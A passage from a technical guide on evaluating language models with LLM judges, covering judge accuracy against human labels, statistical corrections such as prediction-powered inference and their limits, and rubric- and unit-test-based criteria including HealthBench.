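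The most worrying result is that the judges caught only half of the FORTRESS answers rewritten to reverse the verdict. Some of the rewrites may not have reversed it, since LLMs both wrote and checked them, although the researchers reviewed them and found nothing to correct. Each test also has only about ten answers, so a single judge's accuracy has a standard error of around 15 points. Tests this small can identify a disastrous judge but can't rank good ones.

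Judges with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. On AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 81%. Claude missed five of the 16 violations researchers had inserted into the records, while Gemini missed two but wrongly flagged four of the 16 corrected records. Someone screening agents for dangerous behaviour would probably prefer Gemini's errors, because a person can review a false alarm but won't see a violation the judge missed. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o both scored 91%, and Llama cost a small fraction of what Claude or Gemini did, which is a reason to test cheap judges before paying for an expensive one.

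## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting its scores

Before relying on an LLM judge, a developer should find out how often it is right about the responses it will score. The usual method is to draw a random sample of those responses, have people label them and compare their labels with the judge's. The developer can use the same labels to correct the judge's average score, but this saves less human work than many developers hope.

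### The human ceiling

Human labels contain mistakes, so even a perfect judge won't match all of them. Suppose that raters label answers "correct" or "incorrect", that each rater is right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If human raters are right 90% of the time, a judge that is always right would agree with a rater 90% of the time. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the rater's, would agree 86% of the time. A developer who expected 100% agreement might reject both judges, although both are more accurate than the raters. The level of agreement between people, called the human ceiling, is a fairer standard. The name is a little misleading, since a judge can exceed it.

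The 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated this ceiling on two datasets by comparing each annotator with the others. On PandaLM, a set of 894 pairs of answers to general requests, people reached a kappa of 0.920 and the best judge reached 0.753. On 200 technical answers from Judge's Verdict, people reached 0.562 and the best judge 0.620. The best judge on PandaLM was therefore well below the human level, while the best judge on Judge's Verdict was slightly above it, despite having a lower kappa than the PandaLM judge.

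Both comparisons need some caution. The researchers dropped the PandaLM pairs that most annotators had called a tie, which probably raised human agreement. On Judge's Verdict, the judge's lead over people is small for a sample of 200 examples, and picking the best of several judges favours one that scored well by chance.

Some responses are also harder to label than others. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and the average kappa between people was 0.33. The researchers grouped the items by how many people had chosen the most common label, then checked how often LLM judges chose it too.

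| People who chose the most common label | Yes-or-no judge | Judge using a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 75.5% | 34% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 | 93% | 63% |

When only two of five people chose a label, a judge that chose another wasn't necessarily wrong. The bottom row, where all five people agreed, is therefore the best evidence of real errors, and there the judge using the 1–5 scale still missed 37% of the labels. But that row covers only about a quarter of the items, and reporting it alone would make both judges look more accurate than they are on ordinary conversations. It is better to report the results for each level of agreement.

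A judge's accuracy depends on the task, and so does the benefit of switching to a larger judge. In the audit, replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, but lowered it slightly on PandaLM, from 77.9% to 76.9%. No judge was the best on all four datasets. Developers therefore need to check a judge on their own task, and check again whenever they switch to a different judge.

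### Whether a judge can stand in for a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a human annotator. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees better with the rest. The judge gets a small allowance, ε, because human labels cost more. It wins against an annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that it does at least as well after the allowance. The share of annotators it wins against is the winning rate, ω, and the judge passes if ω is at least 0.5. In tests of six LLMs across ten datasets, LLMs could replace people in some cases but not others.

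In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the test to exam-style problems in German law, where graders often disagree. They used 45 solutions to 15 problems. People wrote a third of the solutions alone and a third with AI help, and the rest were model-generated. Each solution received three blind reviews from a pool of five reviewers, plus a grade from the person who wrote the problem. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the same solutions from 0 to 100 using a rubric and a reference solution.

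The judge did well by ordinary measures. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' averages, and its overall mean was within 0.01 points of theirs. The reviewers disagreed widely with each other, and their highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average.

Nagl and colleagues then used the problem writer's grade as the reference and tested whether the judge came as close to it as each reviewer did. On solutions written by people, with or without AI help, the judge came as close as three of the five reviewers and passed (ω = 0.60). On solutions written by models, it did not come as close as any of them (ω = 0.00). Developers comparing models need a judge that works on model-written text. The researchers also ran the usual version of the test, with the blind reviewers as the reference. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed on the human solutions,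 and four other judges failed.

The failure on model-written solutions may partly reflect the sample size. A judge passes only if the data show that it is good enough, so it is more likely to fail when there are few data. With 15 model-written solutions and three reviews of each, a reviewer graded about nine on average, half as many as for the human solutions. The test's designers recommend 50 to 100. Even the pass is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for ω of 0.15 to 0.95. The judge's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on model-written solutions (0.64), which suggests but doesn't establish a real weakness.

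The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and several human labels for each, then replaces one label per item with the judge's. The judge passes if the labels do not agree meaningfully less after the replacement. About 100 items are often enough. LLMs passed in roughly half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

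Passing either test shows that a judge can replace one rater, not that it can replace all of them. The biases of harsh and lenient raters partly cancel out when they split the responses between them, but if one judge grades everything, its bias affects every score.

### How an accurate judge can rank models wrongly

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed mathematically how little agreement reveals about bias. They assumed that each response is either good or bad and that the judge either accepts or rejects it. Three numbers describe the situation:

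- b is the model's true score, the share of its responses that are good.
- p is the true positive rate, the share of good responses that the judge accepts.
- q is the true negative rate, the share of bad responses that the judge rejects.

The judge's agreement with the true verdicts, and its bias, are then:

agreement = b × p + (1 − b) × q

bias = (1 − b) × (1 − q) − b × (1 − p)

A judge raises a model's score when it accepts a bad response and lowers it when it rejects a good one. If these errors are equally common, they cancel out and the bias is zero. The bias is largest when all the errors go one way, reaching 1 − r in either direction, where r is the fraction of responses on which the judge agrees with the human labels.

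If a judge agrees with human labels on 85% of a model's responses, its score for that model can be off by up to 15 points. Suppose model A's true score is 60% and the judge's only errors are accepting bad responses, so A scores 75%. Model B's true score is 80%, but the judge's only errors are rejecting good responses, so B scores 65%. The judge ranks A first although B is 20 points better. Without more information about the errors, the judge's ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the true scores are more than 30 points apart. For models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% on both.

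These are worst cases, but one version of the problem arises easily when the models under test are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 others, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 others. A matches the key on those 80 and on the 15 questions that both A and the judge get wrong, so it scores 95. B matches on the 80 and on only 10 others, so it scores 90. Each extra question a model gets right lowers its score by one point, so the better model ranks lower.

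Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using models from 2023 and 2024. They used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% correct, as the key to grade Claude Sonnet and several hypothetical better versions of it, made by correcting some of its mistakes. They also used Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% correct, to grade the ten leading models on a public leaderboard. Both keys produced rankings that were badly wrong.

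A much less accurate judge can rank models almost correctly if its errors are random. In another experiment, the researchers simulated a judge that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. The resulting ranking was almost the same as the true one. The random errors affected all the models alike, whereas GPT-4 and Llama 3 misjudged particular questions, which put models that got those questions right at a disadvantage.

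### Correcting the average score

One way to correct a judge is to train a small statistical model that predicts human scores from the judge's scores and other measurements. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* did this for how closely a response matched the content of a human-written one. The best LLM judge had a correlation of 0.40 with human scores, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.63. On conversations from another source, the same trained random forest reached only 0.23, below the best judge's 0.41. The correlation for a simpler linear model fell less, from 0.59 to 0.50. A correction fitted to one kind of text may therefore make scores worse on another.

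Comparing models doesn't require correcting every score, because only the averages matter. A method called prediction-powered inference corrects an average directly. The developer has the judge score many responses from a model and has people label a small random sample of them. The difference between the human and judge scores on that sample is an estimate of the judge's bias. If s is the human score and j is the judge's score, with n labelled responses and N unlabelled ones, the corrected score is:

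corrected score = average of j on the N unlabelled responses + average of (s − j) on the n labelled ones

Suppose the judge accepts 76% of the unlabelled responses. On the labelled ones, the human average is 4 points higher than the judge's. The corrected score is 80%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the developer repeated the procedure with new samples. Its variance is:

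variance = Var(j) / N + Var(s − j) / n

Adding judge scores shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends on the number of human labels. The second term can be large enough to make the correction worse than ignoring the judge. Take a model with a true score of 0.80 and a judge with p = 0.85 and q = 0.60:

agreement = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.80

bias = 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.15 = −0.04

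Here Var(s − j) is 0.198, while the variance of the human scores alone is 0.16, so even with unlimited judge scores, the corrected score is less precise than the plain average of the human labels.

The solution is to give the judge less weight:

corrected score = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled responses − judge's average on labelled ones)

If the judge scores the labelled responses lower than the rest, the sample probably contained more bad responses than usual, so the formula raises the human average a little. The weight λ sets how far. Setting it to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best value is:

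λ = Cov(s, j) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(j))

It comes to 0.39 in the example if N is very large. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from the labelled responses.

With the best λ, the judge's contribution depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. The n human labels are worth as much as a larger number of labels without a judge, and the ratio between the two is:

gain = 1 / (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

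As N grows, this approaches 1 / (1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ² is about 0.18. With 10,000 unlabelled responses, 1,000 human labels give the same precision as about 1,190 would without the judge. With unlimited judge scores, they match about 1,220, and the 95% margin of error falls from 2.5 points to 2.2. The improvement from a judge with 80% agreement is small, but it can still pay for itself. A first grading in GDPval cost $86, and at that price 220 more labels would cost about $19,000.

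Agreement is a poor guide to the size of the gain, as these calculated examples show:

| Model's true score | Good responses accepted (p) | Bad responses rejected (q) | Agreement | Bias | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 60% | 80% | −4 points | 1.22 |
| 80% | 75% | 100% | 80% | −20 points | 1.60 |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 | 1.96 |

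The judge with the 20-point bias is more useful than the one with the 4-point bias, because the correction removes the bias and every response that judge accepts is good. The judge in the third row accepts 90% of responses at random. It has 82% agreement and no bias, but its verdicts provide no information about quality. Dorner and colleagues suggest using balanced agreement, the average of p and q, which is 50% for a judge like this.

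A judge's bias varies between the models it scores, so the developer needs new human labels for each model. Labels collected for last year's model show the judge's bias on that model, which may differ from its bias on a stronger one.

### The limit of a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for scores of this yes-or-no kind and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best λ. They then proved that its gain is at most 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. The exact condition is:

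0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b

When the judge's agreement with human labels is no higher than the model's true score, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. An estimate that combines 1,000 human labels with the judge's scores then can't be more precise than one from 2,000 human labels alone, however many responses the judge scores. This is usually the case when a developer tests a new model that is better than any available judge.

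Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge is also right 95% of the time. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all the bad responses, 5% of the total, but also rejects another 5% that are good. Half of its rejections are therefore wrong, so a rejection is weak evidence of a bad response even though the judge rarely errs overall.

The proof looks for the pattern of errors that makes ρ² as large as possible. For a given agreement and true score, p follows from q, so the only thing left to vary is q. The largest value turns out to be at one of the extremes, where the judge rejects either none of the bad responses or all of them. If it rejects none, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it rejects all of them, ρ² comes closest to its limit when the model's score equals the agreement, which we can call x:

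ρ² = (2x − 1) / (2x)

This approaches 0.5 as x approaches 1. Putting it into the formula for the gain gives 2x, which is the limit whenever agreement is above two-thirds. A judge with 80% agreement can therefore give a gain of at most 1.6 on a model that scores at least 80%. When the model correctly answers every question that the judge does, as in the reversed ranking, the limit on yes-or-no questions is only 1.125.

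In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the gains were usually below 2 even where the theorem allowed more. On MMLU, the gain exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far smaller. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert labels, the gain came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the gain was below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier studies of prediction-powered inference, in which the gain rarely exceeded 1.5.

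The theorem often doesn't cover pairwise comparisons, because b is then a win rate. If two models are equally good, b is 0.5, and almost any useful judge has higher agreement than that. A judge that picked the right winner 90% of the time, with no preference for either model, would give a gain of 2.8. But judges are less accurate when models are closely matched, and GPT-4's 70% agreement in such cases on MT-Bench would give a gain of only about 1.19.

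### Where a judge can save more

A judge can give a probability instead of a yes or no, which preserves information about how sure it is. Dorner and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, scoring each evaluated model's answer by the probability the judge assigned to it. The gain increased for every model. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues also proved that the limit of 2 still holds for prediction-powered inference with such scores, under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy.

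A more accurate judge raises the limit. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the mistakes that the model makes (a different ε from the one in the annotator test), the limit is 2/ε, which is 4 for half as many mistakes and 20 for a tenth as many. A program's tests, the source material or an expert's reference answer can make a judge's verdicts more accurate even if the judge isn't a better model. Writing references also takes expert time, but one reference can be reused for every model a developer tests, while a human verdict covers only one response.

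A developer can also choose which responses people label. One option is to split the prompts into groups, called strata, and apply the correction within each. A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some subjects, so the gain could exceed 2 there. Dorner and colleagues tested this on the 57 subjects in MMLU. No subject had a gain above 2 when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, but six did when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

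If only the ranking matters, the developer can choose λ to estimate the difference between two models as precisely as possible. This works better than correcting each model's score separately and then subtracting. But a model's estimated score then changes with the model it is compared with, so the results may rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

These limits apply only when the developer needs an unbiased average. The judge with 80% agreement, which was worth only 220 extra labels, rejects 24% of the responses, and half of those are bad, compared with one in five in a random sample. Even this mediocre judge therefore saves a lot of reading for someone looking for failures to fix, study or use in training. But reading only the rejected responses would miss the 40% of bad responses that the judge accepts, so it isn't enough to show that a model is safe.

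### Accepting a little bias

The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. An estimate with a small bias can be closer to the truth on average if it varies less from sample to sample. Statisticians measure this with the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

One source of improvement is knowledge of the judge's error rates. If a developer knew p and q exactly, the judge's verdicts alone would be enough to calculate the true score:

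true score = (share accepted − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1)

In the running example, this gives (0.76 − 0.40) / 0.45 = 0.80. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this approach, which models the judge's errors, with prediction-powered inference, which corrects only their average effect.

The formula is very sensitive to mistakes in p and q. If the developer believed p was 0.90 when it was really 0.85, the estimate would be 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72, which is 8 points too low. Collecting more judge scores wouldn't correct this error. Measuring a judge's error rates on one model and using them for another is therefore risky.

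*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates together with the true score. A labelled response can be good or bad, and the judge can accept or reject it. The probabilities of these four outcomes depend on b, p and q. For example, the probability that a response is good and the judge accepts it is b × p. An unlabelled response has only two outcomes, acceptance or rejection. Maximum likelihood, a standard method, finds the values of b, p and q that make the observed counts most probable.

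With few human labels, this can produce implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict p and q to 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled responses. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the data and no strong prior assumptions. With 1,000 labels in the running example, p would have to lie between about 0.84 and 0.86, and q between about 0.56 and 0.64. Fewer labels would make these intervals wider.

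To explain why restrictions help, Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which the developer fixes p and q at single values. If the values are right, the gain over using human labels alone is:

gain = 1 + (N / n) × ρ²

Unlike the earlier formula, this one puts no upper limit on the gain. With 1,000 labels and 10,000 judge scores, the gain in the example is 2.8, compared with 1.19 for prediction-powered inference. If the fixed values are wrong, the estimate is biased, and collecting more data does not remove the bias. Holding them fixed can still give a better estimate when the sample is small, because the reduction in variance outweighs the bias, but it gives a worse one when the sample is large enough. Which error rate matters more depends on how many of the model's responses are bad. If only 5% are bad, a mistake in the rate at which the judge rejects good responses causes 19 times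 as much bias as an equal mistake in the rate at which it catches bad ones.

In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe responses, restricting the ranges reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and other established methods, equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, equivalent to about 43% more labels. The improvements were largest when labels were scarce.

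These experiments don't show how the method works on leading models, because the models evaluated were small and weak, with 0.5 billion parameters in one case and 7 billion in the other, and the judges were much larger. The method also uses the same labels to set the ranges and to estimate the score, which the theory doesn't cover. Shen and colleagues report that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that unrestricted maximum likelihood and an improved form of prediction-powered inference are equally precise in large samples. A developer with thousands of labels therefore has little reason to accept the extra assumptions, while one with a hundred might gain from them.

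## Stating what counts as good with rubrics and unit tests

Correcting a judge's scores with human labels assumes that people have already decided what counts as a good answer. Written criteria make that decision explicit. Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Contextual AI propose breaking response quality into natural language unit tests. Each test is a question about a response, such as "Does the response directly address the prompt's query or topic?" An evaluator scores every test separately, and a formula combines the scores.

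The argument for steerable evaluators is that quality has several parts, which can conflict, and a single verdict doesn't show how much each part counted. Stating the criteria and their weights lets people see and change how much each part counts. Raters who share the criteria should then agree more often, and developers should learn more from the results.

The first two steps are well supported. Cao and colleagues found that judges often agree about the attributes of two answers and still pick opposite winners, and you can't tell from a reward model's score whether its raters cared more about accuracy or brevity. The evidence for the later steps, which depend on how people write the criteria, is mixed.

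### Writing and weighting criteria

Take the request "How can I defrost a whole chicken quickly?" A developer could write a rubric for it like this:

1. Read real responses and note what went wrong. Suppose some suggest leaving the chicken on the counter, where bacteria multiply, others never say to cook it straight after thawing, and others take five paragraphs to describe one method.
2. Write a criterion for each failure, and split any criterion that asks two things at once. "Is the response safe and brief?" has no clear answer when a response is only one of the two.
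3. Say what evidence satisfies each criterion. A response could meet "mentions safety" with the words "be careful", but it couldn't meet "warns against thawing at room temperature" that way.
4. Set the weights according to what the answer is for.
5. Have people and the judge apply the rubric to new responses. Look at the cases where they disagree, and at any where a clearly worse response wins.
6. Revise the criteria and regrade every response with the final version.

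Suppose response A describes only the cold-water method, in 40 words, while response B takes 150 words and adds both warnings. The developer tries one set of weights for a voice assistant and another for a food-safety website.

| Criterion | A | B | Weight, voice assistant | Weight, food-safety website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a method faster than the fridge | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Warns against thawing at room temperature | No | Yes | 1 | 3 |
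| Says to cook the chicken straight after thawing | No | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Stays under 60 words | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| Points for A | | | 7 | 5 |
| Points for B | | | 6 | 10 |

A wins for the voice assistant and B wins for the website, although the verdicts on the four criteria are the same in both cases. Someone who dislikes the result can point to the weight they would change.

The weights can still be misleading. The first criterion has the largest weight for the voice assistant but doesn't affect this comparison, because both responses meet it. A wins whenever brevity counts for more than the two warnings combined. Adding a criterion can also change the result without anyone deciding that safety should count for more. If the developer added a third warning worth one point, say about washing hands, and B included it, the voice-assistant scores would tie at 7.

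Vague criteria leave room for leniency. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts and GPT-4.1-mini rated how fully answers to research questions covered each rubric item, on a scale with labels only at its two ends. The experts chose "completely" 12.3% of the time, and the model 26.0%. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding representative examples and context, and asking about each criterion in a separate call, tended to increase agreement between LLM judges and people, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it.

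A short list of well-chosen criteria can catch more errors than a long one. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared EvalGen, which lets people choose the criteria, with an older tool that generates them automatically. On 100 product descriptions, four checks from EvalGen caught 73% of the bad ones, while nine automatic checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On 84 records of medical calls, both sets caught a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks instead of five. The researchers chose the criteria and labelled the outputs themselves, which probably helped their tool.

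Disagreement between LLMs can show which examples experts should label. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to improve a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling remarks in tutoring sessions. Six LLMs applied an early version of the codebook to 6,595 remarks. Experts then labelled cases where the models strongly disagreed and explained their labels, and an LLM turned the explanations into new rules. LLMs that followed the new rules matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that two experts had refined over six months. When the experts instead answered general questions about the rules without seeing the cases, the best result was 60.5%. Experts apparently explain their standards better when they are looking at a difficult case.

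### Agreement between raters who share criteria

The best-known evidence that written criteria make evaluation more consistent comes from a small experiment in the LMUnit paper, released in December 2024 and published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025. Fifteen experienced annotators, split into three groups, compared responses to 20 queries. One group chose the response it preferred. Another chose after assessing each response against a general five-point quality specification, and the third chose after answering unit tests specific to the query. Four experienced annotators had written four to eight of these tests per query in advance, to check that a response was accurate and that the retrieved documents supported it.

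| Group | Fleiss' kappa | Reported agreement | Unanimous queries | Queries with a near-even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.04 | 71% | 3 | 12 |
| General specification | 0.32 | 80% | 7 | 7 |
| Unit tests | 0.52 | 86% | 11 | 5 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The percentages in the next column look much better than the kappas, apparently because "agreement" means the share of a group that chose the more popular response. The paper's counts fit this reading exactly if each group had five people. With five people, that share can't fall below 60%, and it would average 69% if each person tossed a coin. The unguided group's 71% is therefore hardly better than chance. The probability that two members of the same group agreed works out at 54% without guidance, 67% with the specification and 77% with unit tests.

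The sample is small, but the gain from having some criteria is probably real. Treating the 20 queries as a random sample gives each difference between groups a standard error of roughly 8 points. The unit tests' 23-point lead over no guidance is about three standard errors. Their 10-point lead over the general specification could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that tests written for each query are better than one good general standard. With five people in each group, a single careless or unusually careful annotator could also have shifted the results. The unguided raters agreed less often than the people in the MT-Bench study did, so the queries may have been unusually hard to judge, in which case criteria would help less elsewhere.

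The higher agreement is good evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that the raters chose better responses. In the unit-test group, annotators chose the response that passed the most tests 89% of the time, so they had largely adopted the standard of the people who wrote the tests. If every annotator had received the single test "Is this response longer than the other one?", kappa would have been close to 1. The actual tests checked for much more sensible things, like accuracy and support from the documents, but the study has no independent measure of quality, such as an expert's count of factual errors in the chosen responses.

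LLM judges can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the wording of existing rubrics without using any human labels. This made the judges more consistent with one another but no closer to human judgments. Clearer wording can lead every judge to interpret a rubric the same way, but that interpretation may be wrong.

### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

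HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses written criteria on a far larger scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations and was created by 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for content that a response should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI search summaries. The median number of criteria per summary was 12, and the range was 2 to 48. About 85% of the criteria applied to one specific conversation, and the rest came from a shared set of 34 "consensus" criteria. About 30% described content to avoid.

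Even when given a stated criterion, physicians often disagreed about whether a response met it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts on the consensus criteria. The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random in that proportion would disagree 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, lower than the unit-test group's 0.52 and close to the figure for the general specification.

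Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this disagreement, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion they applied also had little effect on how often they disagreed. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Adding the missing details to a conversation might therefore help more than rewriting the criteria. The gain would be small, though, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases.

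*GAPS* (2025), a rival medical test, makes a different criticism of HealthBench, that its physicians chose the weights without explaining transparently why one element ranked above another. GAPS generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. Guidelines can establish which treatment the evidence supports, but someone still has to decide, based on their priorities, how many points to deduct for a missing warning compared with a confusing explanation. Critics can at least see HealthBench's weights and recalculate the scores with different ones.

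### What developers get from separate scores

For *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners at a large technology company who had tried a tool that reported only win rates. The practitioners asked for results on each criterion, because a win rate doesn't show what to fix.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested whether such a breakdown is useful. They asked 16 LLM researchers and engineers to examine model outputs with LMUnit, their own model for scoring unit tests, and with an ordinary LLM judge. Participants listed an average of 7.4 types of error with LMUnit and 3.2 with the judge. They also listed an average of 10.8 attributes of the responses with LMUnit and 4.2 with the judge. All 16 preferred LMUnit. Thirteen changed how they selected or processed their training data as a result, and six reported improvements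 of 10 points or more on their own evaluations.

Some of this difference comes from the form of the output. A list of eight test results names more attributes than a single verdict with an explanation, so readers will naturally write down more of them. The extra errors matter only if they were real and worth fixing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how combining healthcare analytics with electronic health records improves patient care. The response fails one test because it doesn't describe the main challenge addressed in an American government plan for 2015–2020, which the printed question doesn't mention. A developer might well record this as an error, though the user might not have needed that information.

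The reported improvements are also hard to attribute to LMUnit. The participants volunteered, they worked with the tool for only a day or two, and no comparison group spent the same time looking for errors without it. Contextual AI designed both human studies and has an interest in their outcome. The results are still plausible, because a developer who sees that a model fails on citations but not on tone has a better idea of what to do next than one who sees only that the model lost. But the figure of 7.4 against 3.2 is better evidence of how many errors people listed than of how much their systems improved.

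### When more criteria make a judge less accurate

Dividing quality into parts can also make an LLM judge worse at picking the better response. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried several sets of unit tests on the paired responses in the original RewardBench. One set had eight general tests, covering qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and brevity. Another had eight specific tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for each prompt.

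| Tests | Average accuracy | Accuracy on hard chat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One general question about helpfulness | 91.6% | 86.0% |
| Eight general tests, equal weights | 91.0% | 79.9% |
| Eight general tests, one set of fitted weights | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Eight general tests, fitted weights for each section | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| First specific test only | 84.8% | 78.6% |
| Eight specific tests, equal weights | 81.8% | 67.6% |
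| Eight specific tests, earlier ones weighted more | 83.3% | 72.9% |

The specific tests did worse than a single question about whether the response was helpful, and using all eight was worse than using only the first. A likely reason is that later tests covered minor points but counted as much as the main one. Results improved somewhat when each test counted for 20% less than the one before it.

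The general tests did slightly worse than the single question with equal weights and slightly better with fitted weights. The researchers fitted the weights to human preferences in half of RewardBench and tested them on the other half, which probably resembles the first half more closely than a developer's own prompts would. The best result also required different weights for each of the benchmark's four sections, so it depended on knowing which kind of prompt was being scored. With one set of weights for all four sections, the gain over the single question was only 0.6 points.

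RewardBench measures agreement with one set of preferences, so an excellent rubric for a food-safety website that has good reasons to want something else could score badly on it. But most of the tests in this experiment were meant to capture ordinary helpfulness, and the specific tests evidently missed much of it.

Longer descriptions of a criterion often add little. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on eight datasets with increasingly detailed prompts. The simplest asked for a quality score from 1 to 5, the next named a criterion such as "logicality", and the fullest also defined the criterion and described what earned each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.414 with the simplest prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full rubric. Across all the criteria, the paper reports an improvement of no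 more than 4% from detailed rubrics. Moving from the criterion's name to the full rubric raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered Phi-3 Medium's from 0.367 to 0.334.

Definitions had only a small effect on GPT-4, presumably because the model already understood "coherence" much as the human raters did. A definition can help more when a developer means something unusual by a word. Gains were larger, about 0.06 to 0.07 averaged over the models, on the two sets of short stories, where raters scored qualities such as surprise and empathy. These models are old, and the study didn't test whether a judge would follow a definition that contradicted its usual reading of a word, which is what steering requires.

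Other results are more favourable, though modest. In *ResearchQA*, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with experts' preferences less often than experts agreed with one another, and adding a rubric to its prompt reduced the gap from 12.7% to 9.6%. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve a judge, and that the items associated with worse verdicts often overlapped with items people had written, so a criterion can seem sensible to its author and still not help.

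### Criteria written by LLMs

In the LMUnit paper, people wrote the specific tests that helped annotators agree in the human study, while an LLM wrote those that lowered accuracy on RewardBench. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and LLM-written criteria directly on 1,147 pairs of responses, selected for complex requests and misleading surface features. Experts wrote the human criteria from the instructions in each prompt. The LLM-written criteria worked considerably worse, even when they came from state-of-the-art models. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, where the worse response looks less attractive.

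Model-written rubrics often lack expert detail. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models wrote criteria for HealthBench conversations that captured some of the general intent of the physicians' criteria but not their fine-grained clinical requirements. The models came closest to the human criteria when they were shown rubrics for similar questions, so an organisation that already has some good rubrics can reuse them. However, closeness to human wording is an imperfect measure of quality, because two different lists can be equally good. Expert authorship doesn't guarantee quality either. *Rubricon* (2026) left many datasets out of its comparison with human rubrics after reviewing the rubrics in them.

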